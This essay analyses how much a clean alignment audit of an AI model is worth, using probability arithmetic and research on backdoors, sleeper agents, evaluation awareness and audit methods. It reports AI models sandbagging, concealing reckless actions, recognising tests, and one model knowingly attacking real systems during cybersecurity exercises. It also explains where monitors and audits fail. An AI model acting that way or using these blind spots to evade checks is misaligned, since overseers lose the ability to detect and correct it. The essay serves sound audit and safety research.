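Developers of medical tests have to make the same adjustment. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration generally gets worse as the proportions of the diagnoses move further from those in the development data. A popular fix, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor, gave consistently good calibration only when combined with an adjustment for the new proportions. *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in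 Chinese people* moved each model's predictions up or down to suit a population with a different rate of diabetes, without changing the ranking of patients.

The correction requires the prior behind the auditor's figure, which she may never have stated. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses the term "implicit prior" for the base rate that would be consistent with a system's probabilities. Suppose two auditors both report a 1% chance of hidden behaviour. One started from 50%, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/99 and lowers the manager's probability from 10% to about 0.1%. The other started from 1% and found nothing that changed his mind, so the manager should stay at 10%. Their reports would look the same unless each also gave a prior or a likelihood ratio.

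Replacing the prior is valid only if the auditor treats bad and clean models exactly as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a "prior probability shift" as a change in the proportions of the classes but not in the evidence each class produces. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains why this condition often fails in medicine. Many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar. In a population with a lower average, fewer people are over the threshold, and those who are tend to be only just over it. In one of the paper's scenarios, sensitivity falls as the disease becomes rarer, and the likelihood ratio of a negative result rises, so a negative result becomes weaker evidence of health.

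Flattery in chatbots is also a matter of degree. Suppose the developers' training reduces it in every model, so that only 10% of models count as bad, compared with half of those in the trial. Flattery in the remaining bad models would be milder and harder to notice. If the auditor then stated a 2% probability of being bad for 20% of the bad models and 60% of the clean ones, 3.6% of the models given that figure would actually be bad. That is three times the 1.2% that the manager calculates by changing only the prior.

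## Do results on test models carry over to a real model?

Suppose the hospital manager's auditor caught 90% of the altered models in her trials and never flagged an unaltered one. She then examines his model and finds nothing. If her record carries over to his model, his estimate of the chance that it has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to 1.1%. This assumes that her audit would catch a hidden behaviour in his model as reliably as it caught the ones researchers had planted in the test models.

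The inference holds only if behaviours that arise by accident are about as easy to find as planted ones, the manager's model is no better at concealment than the test models were, and the auditor examines it with the same tools, time and care. The manager can check the last condition by asking the auditor how she worked. The other two concern behaviours that nobody knows about, so trials on known behaviours can't show whether they hold.

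Doubt about whether an auditor's trial results carry over to a real model can make her clean report much weaker evidence. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her 90% detection rate in trials doesn't carry over, and that she would then catch only 20% of bad models, her average chance of catching a bad model is 55%. Her clean report then lowers his estimate of the probability that his model is bad only to 4.8%.

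### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk from one real model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 this was Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, and a few customers had access. Anthropic judged that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to serious harm was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

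The audit found no coherent misaligned goals (bad aims that shape most of what a model does). Anthropic considers three explanations: the model may have no unknown dangerous tendencies, it may have some and have hidden them on purpose, or it may have some that the audit didn't bring out often or clearly enough to notice.

Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets, so if it had been deliberately hiding something, it would have given itself away somewhere in the audit. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task alongside its main one, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length in writing, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In another test, an AI investigator tried to extract a password over long conversations, and no recent Claude model could reliably protect it.

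Anthropic's main evidence against the third explanation is the record of its own staff's work with the model, which probably includes the kinds of opportunity for harm that worry the company most. Anthropic accepts that narrowly targeted behaviours, such as a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, would be especially hard to catch. It has "moderate confidence" that the first explanation is "significantly more likely".

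Trials may also understate what a real audit can do. In one earlier exercise, Anthropic's researchers reviewed four deliberately misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 under a much stricter time limit than a real investigation would have, and still found highly concerning deception in all four. They also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models, because of how Anthropic had trained those models, so the exercise is better evidence of sensitivity than of specificity.

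### How much comes from the prior

The audit is only part of Anthropic's argument. Its February 2026 risk report already separated "prior expectations" from the alignment assessment, and added a third claim, that the models could not undermine it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from a "moderately strong prior belief" that the training would not produce a model with coherent misaligned goals.

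That prior comes partly from earlier models, which had shown no warning signs of such goals in heavy use. Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It gave both arguments less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases, and because the deliberately misaligned models were versions of the much weaker Sonnet 4.

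Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's current models, and supports this with four claims.

| Source of the evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
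| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Only the last claim rests on the audit, and the other three make up the auditor's prior. The next table uses invented numbers to show why a reader needs to distinguish the prior from the audit evidence. It gives the probability of hidden behaviour after a clean result from an auditor who never raises false alarms.

| Prior | 30% sensitivity | 75% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
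|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.9% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

If an audit finds nothing, a remaining probability of just over 1% that the model is bad could come from an excellent audit of a model that seemed doubtful or a mediocre audit of one that already seemed good. With a prior of 1%, a clean audit brings the probability below 1% even if the auditor misses 70% of bad models.

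The prior and the audit also both assume that models have limited ability to hide bad goals. The good record of earlier models is reassuring only if those models couldn't have hidden bad goals from so many users. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide that getting caught is too risky and do nothing noticeable for months after release. It thinks this very unlikely in models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, because their ability to act covertly was limited. The audit of Mythos Preview depends on a similar judgement about that model. If Anthropic's tests underestimate how well models keep secrets, the prior and the audit both become weaker, and multiplying them as if they were independent would overstate the combined assurance.

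### The exercise that the audit failed

Anthropic has tested parts of its auditing process in four exercises with deliberately misaligned models. In the latest, it trained a model to put bugs into code only when the model had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal the behaviour or to avoid mentioning it in other situations, but the audit still didn't find it.

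Anthropic reports that its audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises. If we count each exercise as one trial, three successes in four suggest a sensitivity of 75%, but it could be as low as 25% by the 5% convention used earlier. At 25%, a clean result would lower a 10% prior only to 7.7%. Even this estimate is generous, because the earlier work Anthropic cites includes the automated agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. One of the three it missed was passive research sandbagging, which Anthropic considers relevant to the risks it is assessing.

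In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes the failure as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass every evaluation with a fairly simple strategy, if it settled on one during training and nobody noticed. He is still confident that Anthropic is right about the alignment of Mythos Preview itself.

Anthropic gives several reasons not to be alarmed. Its staff didn't use the memory files that activate the behaviour, so a model like this would have done no harm in the company's current work. Its monitoring of models in use detects the bugs, and its monitoring of training detects the data that taught the model to write them. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's safeguards as a whole, but it doesn't help a customer who has only the audit. If a hospital gave its letter-writing model a memory file that was kept from one patient to the next, it could create the condition that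 the audit missed.

The behaviour hidden in most of the earlier test models was also easier to find than a real concealed goal might be. Anthropic says it went to great lengths to make the behaviour hard to find in only one of its major exercises, the auditing game with the reward-seeking model. The earlier test models were versions of Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, all less capable than Mythos Preview.

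Behaviours that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find than planted ones, and Anthropic's account of training gives a reason for each possibility. If a model picked up a bad tendency early and never showed it in later training, nothing pushed that tendency to become subtle, so it may be obvious once something triggers it. If the tendency did show in later training, training would often have penalised its overt forms, so whatever survived is more likely to be covert. An auditor who has practised on models that weren't trained to hide their behaviour is prepared for the first kind of tendency but perhaps not the second.

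### When the model recognises the test

A language model, unlike a blood sample, may behave differently because it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a bad model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the auditor's sensitivity depends on how often the model recognises tests, and which ones.

Suppose a bad model would have a 1% chance of misbehaving in each of an auditor's 300 conversations, the conversations are independent, and she recognises every case of misbehaviour. Her chance of missing the bad model is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The table shows what happens if the model recognises 29% of the conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in those.

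| Which conversations the model recognises | Chance that the audit misses it | Probability of hidden behaviour after a clean result, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| A random 29% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 29%, including every one in which it would have misbehaved | 100% | 10% |

A model that spots tests at random only moderately hinders the auditor, because she can compensate with more conversations. More conversations of the same kind don't help if the model spots exactly the tests that matter.

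According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools for reading Mythos Preview's internals suggested that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected a test without writing this down. An auditor who searched only its written reasoning would have missed those suspicions. The 29% is a real measurement, though the model measured was not a bad one.

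Two sets of tests by the UK AI Security Institute provide evidence about which conversations a model is likely to recognise. In the first, the institute improved the simulated working environment it uses for testing. Models could then no longer reliably tell real deployment data from ordinary deployment tasks run inside the simulation. When prompted, though, they could still tell the institute's alignment tests from harmless real data, so they were recognising the tests by the task itself. This result is closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one, because the tasks that test for sabotage are the ones in which a saboteur would act.

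The AI Security Institute later tested a set of models that included Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and again found that every model could reliably tell its test scenarios from deployment data when prompted. Neither of those two models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute warns that it can't rule out that knowing about the test changed their behaviour. These results show that the models can recognise a test when asked to, but not that they do so unasked or change their behaviour as a result.

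Anthropic tried to measure the effect of recognising a test by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. Mythos Preview then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence that the model wasn't faking good behaviour, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that was. It also didn't apply the technique in its most realistic tests.

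Anthropic's main answer is therefore the record of real use by its staff, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic admits that this use is less varied and less adversarial than its tests. An auditor who has only test conversations lacks even this evidence.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini couldn't scheme

A developer could try to avoid the problem by showing that its model cannot deceive an auditor. Google DeepMind made a similar argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives. To do so, the model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked the necessary abilities.

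Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for flaws in this argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's particular tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack these abilities in real use.

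They chose not to publish likelihood ratios, partly because the tests overlap and so aren't independent. Passing several tests of the same skill is little more reassuring than passing one, just as repeating an audit adds little if every repeat misses the same bad models. Barrett and colleagues judged that the stealth tests gave less independent evidence than their number would imply.

They also object that DeepMind had not shown the model was trying its best. This makes the argument partly circular. To fail the tests on purpose, the model would have to recognise them and conceal its ability, which are the abilities the tests are meant to rule out. A low score is therefore strong evidence of inability only to someone who already thinks the model probably can't fake one.

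Anthropic's argument about secrets has the same weakness, and Anthropic says it can't rule out deliberate underperformance on its secret-keeping tests. It is reassured that results on its tests of secret side tasks have changed plausibly from one model to the next. However, it was surprised that Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 at protecting the password and at taking an action at a chosen low rate. In a separate test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview once deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. Anthropic still considers well-judged sandbagging unlikely, mainly because it would expect to see some related reasoning in the transcripts.

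The reviewers' other main criticism is that DeepMind tested the language model alone, while a deployed model also has tools, stored memory and information about its surroundings. These could give the model some of the situational awareness it lacked in the tests. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini. They still judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

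### Observed, audited and true alignment

Even if results carry over today, they may stop doing so as models improve. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, describes how an auditor could fail to notice. Suppose a developer has found and corrected C failures in a model, U failures remain unknown, and an audit finds each unknown one with probability p. Canale distinguishes three measures:

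observed alignment = C / C = 100%

audited alignment ≈ C / (C + pU)

true alignment = C / (C + U)

Observed alignment counts only the failures that the developer's usual tests detect. The developer has corrected all of these, so observed alignment stays at 100% whatever the model is like. Audited alignment also counts the failures that the audit finds. True alignment counts every failure, and nobody can measure it directly. If the audit raises no false alarms, audited alignment can't be lower than true alignment, because the audit can't find more failures than there are.

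The next table compares an invented older model with a newer one that has more unknown failures, which are also harder to find.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected failures | 90 | 90 |
| Unknown failures | 10 | 90 |
| Chance of finding each | 80% | 8.9% |
| Failures that the audit finds | 8 | 8 |
| Audited alignment | 92% | 92% |
| True alignment | 90% | 50% |

Both audits found 8 failures, so they look identical. If the auditor knew p, the share of a model's failures that the audit finds, she could estimate the total by dividing the number found by p. For the older model, 8/0.80 gives the correct total of 10. But if she uses the same 80% for the newer model, she gets 10 again, and the real total is 90. Canale recommends measuring p on planted failures, but warns that these may be easier to find than natural ones.

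The framework shows that this could happen but doesn't test whether it is happening. In Canale's simulation, the true alignment of each new batch of failures falls from 90% to 48% as the model grows, because Canale assumed that undetected failures multiply fastest. Canale calls the numbers illustrative and makes no forecast. If detection improves as models grow, the gap can close. The research Canale surveys is mixed. Planted backdoors persisted most in the largest models, but in another study that used a very accurate lie detector during training, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

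The measures also count failures within a model, so an audited alignment of 92% doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the model is sound.

### Misses that nobody counts

An auditor who estimates her sensitivity from how often later events proved her wrong will usually overestimate it. Developers investigate the models she flags but rarely go back to the ones she clears, so they discover her false alarms but few of her misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive go on to have a biopsy.

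Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, of which 100 are bad. She flags 50 of the bad models and 40 of the sound ones. Developers investigate every flagged model but only a random tenth of the models she cleared.

| | Bad models | Sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 50 | 40 |
| Cleared and investigated | 5 | 86 |
| Cleared and never investigated | 45 | 774 |

The auditor caught 50 of the 55 bad models that were investigated, an apparent sensitivity of 91%, but her real sensitivity is 50%. If developers had investigated none of the models she cleared, she would have appeared to catch every bad one.

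A random follow-up is still very useful if interpreted correctly. Developers investigated 91 cleared models and found hidden behaviour in five, or 5.5%. That is the probability of hidden behaviour after a clean report, which the manager wants to know, and calculating it doesn't require the auditor's sensitivity.

AI models have no equivalent of the biopsy, and a second audit with the same methods would probably miss the same models. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that didn't depend on an AI's scores. They found few important misses. Reading transcripts this way checks whether the scoring overlooked visible bad behaviour, but it can't reveal behaviour that the model never showed.

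Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use gives a small example of how detection can differ between planted and real cases. Researchers added five transcripts from a staged attack to a day's traffic, and the system's filters selected four of them for human review. The system also found several of the most important real incidents. But it filtered out two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because the filters focused on more serious dangers.

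### Were the incidents of 2026 misses?

Incidents can also reveal misses, and in two cases from 2026 Anthropic has compared what happened with what it had believed. The first involved early versions of Mythos Preview, which sometimes took reckless measures to get round obstacles and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic writes that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first used the model internally. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar behaviour, but it wasn't clear how this would carry over to real use.

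The most concerning behaviour in the early stages appeared during real work rather than in Anthropic's evaluations, so the checks before that work missed it. It counts as detected if the audit includes the trial period, because Anthropic then changed the training, and all the severe incidents it saw involved earlier versions. By then, though, staff had used those versions extensively and some outside users had tried them.

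The second case is Claude Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic described its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. During cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 then took offensive actions on the real internet. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the model's environment that this was false, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's stated belief about being tested explains its actions.

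Anthropic calls these actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. It may have been more lenient at first. One critic, Nathan Calvin, says in a list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and later backed away from this.

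Whether this was a miss depends on what the earlier assessment had claimed. The incidents are consistent with a finding that the model has no secret long-term goal, but they count against any broader assurance that it wouldn't knowingly harm outsiders while carrying out a task. Anthropic seems to trust its assessments somewhat less because of the incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating.

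Two cases aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, since nobody knows how many other clean assessments were wrong. But a surprise about one model can reasonably change what people believe about others that passed the same audit. If the manager had put his auditor's sensitivity at 90% and lowers that to about 70% after an incident elsewhere, his estimate of the chance that his own model has a hidden behaviour should rise from 1.1% to 3.2%, even though he has learned nothing new about that model.

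## What makes a clean result worth more?

An auditor can make her clean reports more reassuring by missing fewer bad models, provided she still clears most sound ones. Asking more questions may not help if the hidden behaviour needs a trigger she never thinks of. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that models with a planted trigger behave normally under almost all conditions. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that remain while the behaviour is dormant. These may be in the training data, the model's internals, or how the model responds to further training.

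### Access to the training data and the internals

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how much an auditor's access matters. Some developers let customers finetune a model (train it further on their own data), and a malicious customer can use this to get round the model's safeguards. The researchers had an AI agent audit 13 finetuned models, eight altered with known attacks and five trained on harmless data, such as text in Kashmiri. The agent gave each model a risk score without knowing which were which.

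One attack trains a model to answer harmful requests only when they are written in a cipher. The altered model seems relatively safe when questioned in ordinary English. The agent read three of the training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the altered one answered the question. An auditor without the training data would have had to guess the cipher.

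The table shows how often the agent flagged the altered models when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| What the agent could use | Altered models flagged | Probability after a clean result, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1.4% | 10.0% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| Conversation and training data | 20.3% | 8.2% |
| The same, plus safety tests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 5.5% |
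| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 4.7% |

The training data was far more useful than conversation alone, but adding a tool sometimes made the results worse. The drop to 4.2% is probably less serious than it looks, because the agent audited harmless models only 100 times with each set of tools. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows only one, and a few high scores can push the threshold up. When Egler and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms, the agent caught 59.5% with the same tools.

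Better tools also exposed real weaknesses in the harmless models. For example, the model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, although not very helpfully. The study counts a high score for such a model as a false alarm, so the specificity it reports depends partly on what counts as harmless.

Microsoft's scanner searches for hidden triggers without the training data. A model may memorise the examples that taught it a trigger, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of them, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether these phrases have an unusual effect on the model. It found 36 of 41 altered models and flagged none of 13 benign ones, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. At those rates, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden trigger to 1.3%, but only for triggers like the ones in that test.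 Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a model they had altered and found only weak evidence of memorised examples (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

Their own method doesn't require them to guess the trigger or the behaviour. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the public model learns only the suspect's normal processing. The researchers then give both models a wide range of prompts and look for where their internal activity differs most. One suspect model quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and the largest differences pointed to that subject.

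This gives the auditor a good place to start, but it only ranks prompts, so she would still have to set a threshold for a flag and test it on clean models. The prompts must also include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few such prompts by hand, on the grounds that any large collection would contain them.

A detector can also catch every bad model yet never label any model clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a small trial of a scanner that can label a model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". The scanner labelled all three altered models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious", so in this trial "suspicious" indicated a sound model. The manager could read the label that way, but three altered models are too few for him to rely on it. By the 5% convention used earlier, the scanner might still label up to 63% of altered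 models "suspicious", and the label would then lower his 10% only to 6.6%.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

An auditor who can train the model has another way to look for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests the idea that a model which already shows a behaviour in some situations needs less training to show it everywhere. Suppose the hospital manager fears that his model sometimes leaves obvious risks out of its letters. The auditor would proceed as follows:

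1. She collects a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly ignoring a risk. They don't need to contain the trigger.
2. She picks a small random share of the model's adjustable parameters, say 5%, and freezes the rest.
3. She trains the model on the examples for 100 steps. Every ten steps, she gives it new questions, and an AI judge scores how strongly its answers show the behaviour.
4. She does the same with a control, a similar model that she believes lacks the behaviour.

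If the manager's model picks up the behaviour much faster than the control, she flags it. She has to limit the share of parameters she trains, because if she trains too many, both models learn the behaviour and the difference between them shrinks. Neither model learns anything if she trains too few, so she has to try several shares.

Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, and models differ too. To allow for this, the researchers divide the final score by the score that the same model reaches when the training can adjust everything:

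recovered elicitability = score after limited training / score after full training

They first made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each pair had a control and an altered model that misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. One altered model accepted users' bad reasoning, one ignored risks, one left tasks unfinished, one argued against shutting down AI systems, and one recommended tempting short-term choices. The controls behaved well whether or not their answers were supposed to be reviewed.

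The researchers tried ten prompt attacks on every model, such as writing the start of a confession for it to finish, and took 100 answers to each attack. The altered models and their controls appeared to reveal the behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so a clean result from these attacks would not have helped an auditor tell an altered model from a control. But when the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, the altered model learned its behaviour faster than the control in all five pairs.

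They then tested seven models from AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of altered models. This time the examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing AI companies' internal safety checks and urging rapid release. All seven models learned faster than the unaltered original, most clearly when the researchers trained 10% to 20% of the adjustable parameters.

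The last tests used released models in which nobody had deliberately planted the behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. When the researchers trained 15% to 25% of the adjustable parameters, it expressed about as much distress as when they trained all of them, while two models from other developers did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger these claims, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

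These cases are encouraging because a method that works only on planted behaviour would be of little use to the manager. But other researchers had already found both behaviours, so the team knew which examples to write. In a real audit, someone has to guess the behaviour first. If the auditor tests for ignored risks and the model secretly favours a drug company, her clean result is no evidence against that favouritism. Nobody yet knows how closely the examples must resemble the hidden behaviour.

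The study doesn't establish the method's miss rate or false-alarm rate, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Even if we count the seven AuditBench models as seven detections out of seven, the sensitivity could be as low as 65%. At that sensitivity, a clean result would lower the manager's 10% estimate to 3.7% at best. The researchers also chose those seven models because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the results don't cover weaker tendencies.

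One experiment shows how an audit could miss a hidden behaviour. The researchers trained each of the five altered Qwen models on examples of all five behaviours, without using the controls. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models learned their own behaviour nearly as well as with full training. All five models, including the lazy one, struggled to learn laziness, so an auditor without a control would probably have cleared the lazy model.

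### Distillation for incrimination

The auditor can also train a second model and question that one, a method called distillation for incrimination. Using it, Prasanna and colleagues got more confessions from student models than from the altered models themselves.

The students and the altered models all started from the same ordinary Llama model. Each student learned from an altered model's answers by matching the probabilities that model gave to its 20 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), rather than only copying the tokens it chose. These probabilities can carry traces of a tendency even when the conversation is unrelated to it.

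For example, one altered model became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The student model's training data contained only single replies, so it could not have shown this change. Yet at its peak, the student disclosed the behaviour in over 80% of its answers, compared with 22.5% for the original model. In a separate test across all 14 behaviours, the researchers removed every training answer that displayed the behaviour, which didn't significantly change how often the students disclosed it.

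For some behaviours, confessions rose early in training and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the student first learns the tendency and later learns to hide it. An auditor should therefore question the student at several stages of training, because the final version may be as secretive as the original.

A specific confession from a student is strong evidence, since students of a sound model rarely make one. If the student confesses to nothing, the manager learns much less, because the method can fail in several ways:

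- The original may conceal too well. Models with the harsher concealment training confessed in 0.3% of answers, and their students in only 7% at their peak.
- The student may be too different from the original. Students based on a smaller Llama model confessed in 18% of answers, less often than the originals.
- The tendency may not transfer. When the researchers tried a model with a planted trigger, its student didn't acquire the trigger.

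Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that his model has been trained to flatter, and that such a model would conceal it as well as the models with the harsher training did. The student of such a flatterer confessed to flattery in 19% of answers at its peak, compared with at most 1.5% for the student of a sound model. One confession from his model's student should therefore raise the manager's estimate from 10% to at least 58%, while one answer without a confession should lower it only to about 8%.

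An auditor looking for flattery could make up for infrequent confessions by reading more answers. But for ten of the 14 behaviours, confessions appeared in an average of only about 2% of answers from the students of these secretive models, hardly more often than they might in answers from a sound model's student. Before anyone relies on a clean result from this method, someone must measure how often the whole procedure misses models that hide their behaviour as well as the audited model might.

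### Three methods are not always better than one

Suppose the auditor uses three methods, each with a 30% miss rate and 95% specificity, and reports a clean result only if all three find nothing. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

clean-result likelihood ratio = (0.30 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.03

This lowers the manager's 10% to 0.35%. If the three methods always make the same errors, the second and third add nothing, and the figure falls only to 3.4%. The table includes two cases in between.

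| How the errors are related | Bad models that all three miss | Sound models that all three clear | Probability after a clean result, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 2.7% | 85.7% | 0.35% |
| One bad model in ten evades every method, and other errors are independent | 11.0% | 85.7% | 1.4% |
| All three miss the same bad models, but their false alarms are independent | 30% | 85.7% | 3.7% |
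| All three make the same errors | 30% | 95% | 3.4% |

When the methods miss the same models but raise different false alarms, three clean results are slightly weaker evidence than one. The extra methods flag more sound models without catching any more bad ones, so bad models make up a larger share of those that pass. Adding methods also eventually weakens the evidence if one bad model in ten evades all of them. After ten clean results, the manager would face a 1.8% chance that the model is bad, compared with 1.4% after three.

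The auditor could instead report a clean result whenever at least two of the three methods find nothing. This would cut her false-alarm rate from 14% to under 1%. But even if all errors were independent, the chance that a model reported clean has the hidden behaviour would be 2.4% instead of 0.35%. If the manager needs to rely on a clean report, she would do better to flag the model when any method finds something, and then investigate.

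Some evidence suggests that real methods fail in the same cases. Prasanna and colleagues also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Its descriptions included the hidden behaviour 32% to 41% of the time for models with the simpler concealment training, but only 5% to 6% of the time for models with the harsher kind, on which distillation also did badly. Across the 14 behaviours, the tool's success rate correlated strongly with the students' confession rate (0.89, where 1 is perfect). The researchers accept that distillation may be no more helpful than using the tool.

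Repeating one method has the same problem. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each model and had another agent review them all. With false alarms held to 1%, the combined system caught 50.7% of the altered models, compared with 20.3% for single audits with the same tools. Ten independent audits would have caught about 90% if one success counted as a catch, although false alarms would have risen to nearly 10%. The review still helped. With no false alarms, the combined system caught 49.4% and single audits caught 5.6%.

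The auditor should look for methods that fail for different reasons. Conversation fails when she doesn't know the trigger, and a review of the training data fails when each document looks innocent. Limited-parameter finetuning can reveal a behaviour when she doesn't know its trigger, but only if she has guessed the behaviour. These differences suggest that the methods would miss hidden behaviours in different models, but she can't be sure until she has run them all on the same altered models.

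### Known models in the real audit

Organisers can measure these errors during the real audit by blind seeding, which means mixing known altered and clean models in with the model under audit. Suppose they send the auditor the manager's model with 20 altered models and 20 clean ones, labelled only by number, so she has to treat each one as if its release depended on her. If she catches 18 of the altered models and clears 19 of the clean ones, a clean report on the manager's model lowers his estimate from 10% to 1.2%, as long as her record on the seeded models applies to the behaviour he fears.

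In a separate trial, an auditor may take more care than usual because she knows someone is scoring her. With blind seeding, her record comes from the same weeks, tools and deadlines as her report on the manager's model. If she was rushed and missed half the altered models, the manager will know to discount her clean report, however good her earlier results were.

Mixed sets of models are already common in research. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a set of language models, about half of which had planted triggers. Researchers use such sets to test detectors, whereas blind seeding adds a model whose true state nobody knows.

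The auditor must not be able to pick out the seeded models by other means. Organisers could make them from copies of the manager's model, so that they all have the same style and abilities. The clean copies would need harmless extra training, or the auditor could identify the altered ones from any sign of finetuning. Even then, an auditor who could compare the weights of all 41 models might notice that one had no extra training and conclude that it was the manager's. An AI auditor that starts afresh with each model can't make that comparison. It would also be far cheaper than a person, who would need more than two years at three weeks per model.

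If the seeded models are made from copies of the manager's model, any hidden behaviour in that model is probably in the clean copies too. The organisers will then record false alarms when the auditor correctly flags those copies. They should therefore include some clean models from elsewhere, and investigate if she flags many of the clean copies for the same reason.

Blind seeding measures how well the auditor finds planted behaviours. It can't show whether a behaviour that arose by accident is as easy to find, or whether the manager's model is better than the altered ones at recognising a test. The organisers can partly address this by planting some behaviours weakly and training some models to conceal them. They can also ask the manager what worries him most. If he fears that his model favours a drug company, they should make some of the altered models favour one, and he should ask how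 many of those the auditor caught.

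## What may be claimed after a clean audit?

The hospital manager's auditor has found nothing and now has to write her report. She could make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| We found no hidden behaviour. | A record of what she did |
| We found none, using methods that catch a stated share of models with a stated behaviour. | A blind trial of the same audit on altered models and clean controls |
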